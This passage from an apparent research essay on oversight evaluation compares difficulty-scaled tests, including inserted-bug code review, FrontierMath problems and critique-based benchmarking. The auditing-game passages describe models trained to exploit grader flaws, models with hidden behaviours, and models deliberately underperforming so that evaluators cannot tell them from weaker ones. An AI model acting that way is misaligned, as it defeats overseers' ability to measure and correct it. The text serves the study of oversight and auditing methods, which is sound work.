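Stability also affects how much computing power the estimator needs. For an argument d levels deep, the protocol guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), and the estimator has to be accurate enough to keep a dishonest prover from gaining that much. In the proof, the estimator's computing power grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, this alone multiplies the computing power by 4^22, or about 2 × 10^13, though an estimator may need much less in practice. An earlier version of the paper had a definition of stability that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current co-authors found and corrected the mistake. The corrected theorem leaves open how many of the arguments people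 care about have a stable form.

### Tests with more realistic structure

Other tests start from the kind of work people want to oversee and add something that makes answers easier to mark. The table compares them with products of two primes on the four requirements for a scale of difficulty.

| Test | Adjustable difficulty | Reliable order | Free of shortcuts | Relevance to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
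| Products of two random primes | Yes, in fine steps | Yes, for known methods | Yes, if the generator is sound | Weak |
| Bugs inserted into real code | Only roughly | Not established | Doubtful, since insertion can leave traces | Strong for code review |
| Models trained with a hidden objective | Only roughly | Some evidence for current auditing methods | Doubtful, since training leaves traces | Strong for auditing |
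| Open mathematical problems with checkers | No | Only experts' estimates | Mostly, apart from faulty checkers | Strong for some mathematics |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | Not in advance | Only after the test | Partly | Strong where critics can point to errors |

In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had just found it. CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, compared with about 25% for qualified people paid to review the code. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The 63% isn't comparable to the other two figures, because it measures which critique reviewers preferred rather than the share of bugs found. Nobody had a complete list of ChatGPT's own bugs,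 so nobody could compute the share that CriticGPT caught.

The answer key for the altered code is also incomplete. If a reviewer reports a problem other than the inserted bug, it may be a real bug that nobody planted or a false alarm, and someone has to check which it is. CriticGPT reported some bugs that didn't exist.

Inserted bugs are reasonable but imperfect substitutes for natural ones. In 2014 René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of them, tests that caught the fault also caught more of the small artificial changes researchers commonly make to code than tests that missed it. In 2025 the SWE-smith project generated about 50,000 training tasks by breaking working programs in 128 code repositories. The BugPilot paper reported that bugs an AI agent accidentally introduced while adding a feature were better training material than bugs made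 on purpose.

In an auditing game, researchers plant a goal in a model for others to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of an automated grader, including some that they had described to it but never rewarded it for exploiting. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

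AuditBench, released in 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The training method strongly affected how easily auditors could detect the behaviour, so a test-maker can roughly adjust the difficulty by choosing a different method. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, one team trained models to deliberately do badly on tests, and another team couldn't reliably tell them from models that were simply less able.

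The planted goals can leave traces, as planted solutions do. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow topic changes its internal activity even on unrelated text. By amplifying this change, they could make the model produce text resembling the training data. An auditor who relies on such traces may miss a bad goal that a model acquired gradually during ordinary training.

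Open mathematical problems have no planted solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page introduces 14 research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose answers a program can check. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a symmetry group called M23. When a problem requires a construction that works for every whole number, the solver submits an algorithm, and the checker tries it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction.

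These problems matter to mathematicians, but they are a poor measure of AI systems' ability. The contributors guessed that the best-suited mathematician would need between one week and ten years of full-time work for an even chance of success, and mostly said that these guesses might be no better than noise. Some problems may have no solution. Epoch AI aimed for at least an 80% chance that each had one, though contributors were often unsure. Once anyone solves a problem, it leaves the set, so later systems can't be compared on it. A company could also solve one by running an enormous search, or by exploiting a mistake in a checker. Because every problem needs a checker, the set favours concrete problems over work such as building a theory. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even the most impressive AI results in mathematics up to July 2026 had applied known techniques.

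In critique-resilient benchmarking, the method of Marro and colleagues, an answer counts as correct unless a critic establishes an error in it. They had eight models each write one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics and answer one another's, which produced 2,464 question-answer pairs. The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their scores in three mathematics competitions. It hardly changed when GPT-3.5, which had written valid questions in only eight of the fields, replaced the human judges. This is good evidence that a weak judge can rule on specific objections. But the competitions all have answer keys, so the agreement with their scores doesn't show that the method works where no key exists.

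An obfuscated argument would pass this test because a critic has to say where the error is. Critics can object that an answer leaves out key steps, but that doesn't help when every step is there and one is wrong. Researchers could insert an error into a long, correct proof and count how many critics miss it.
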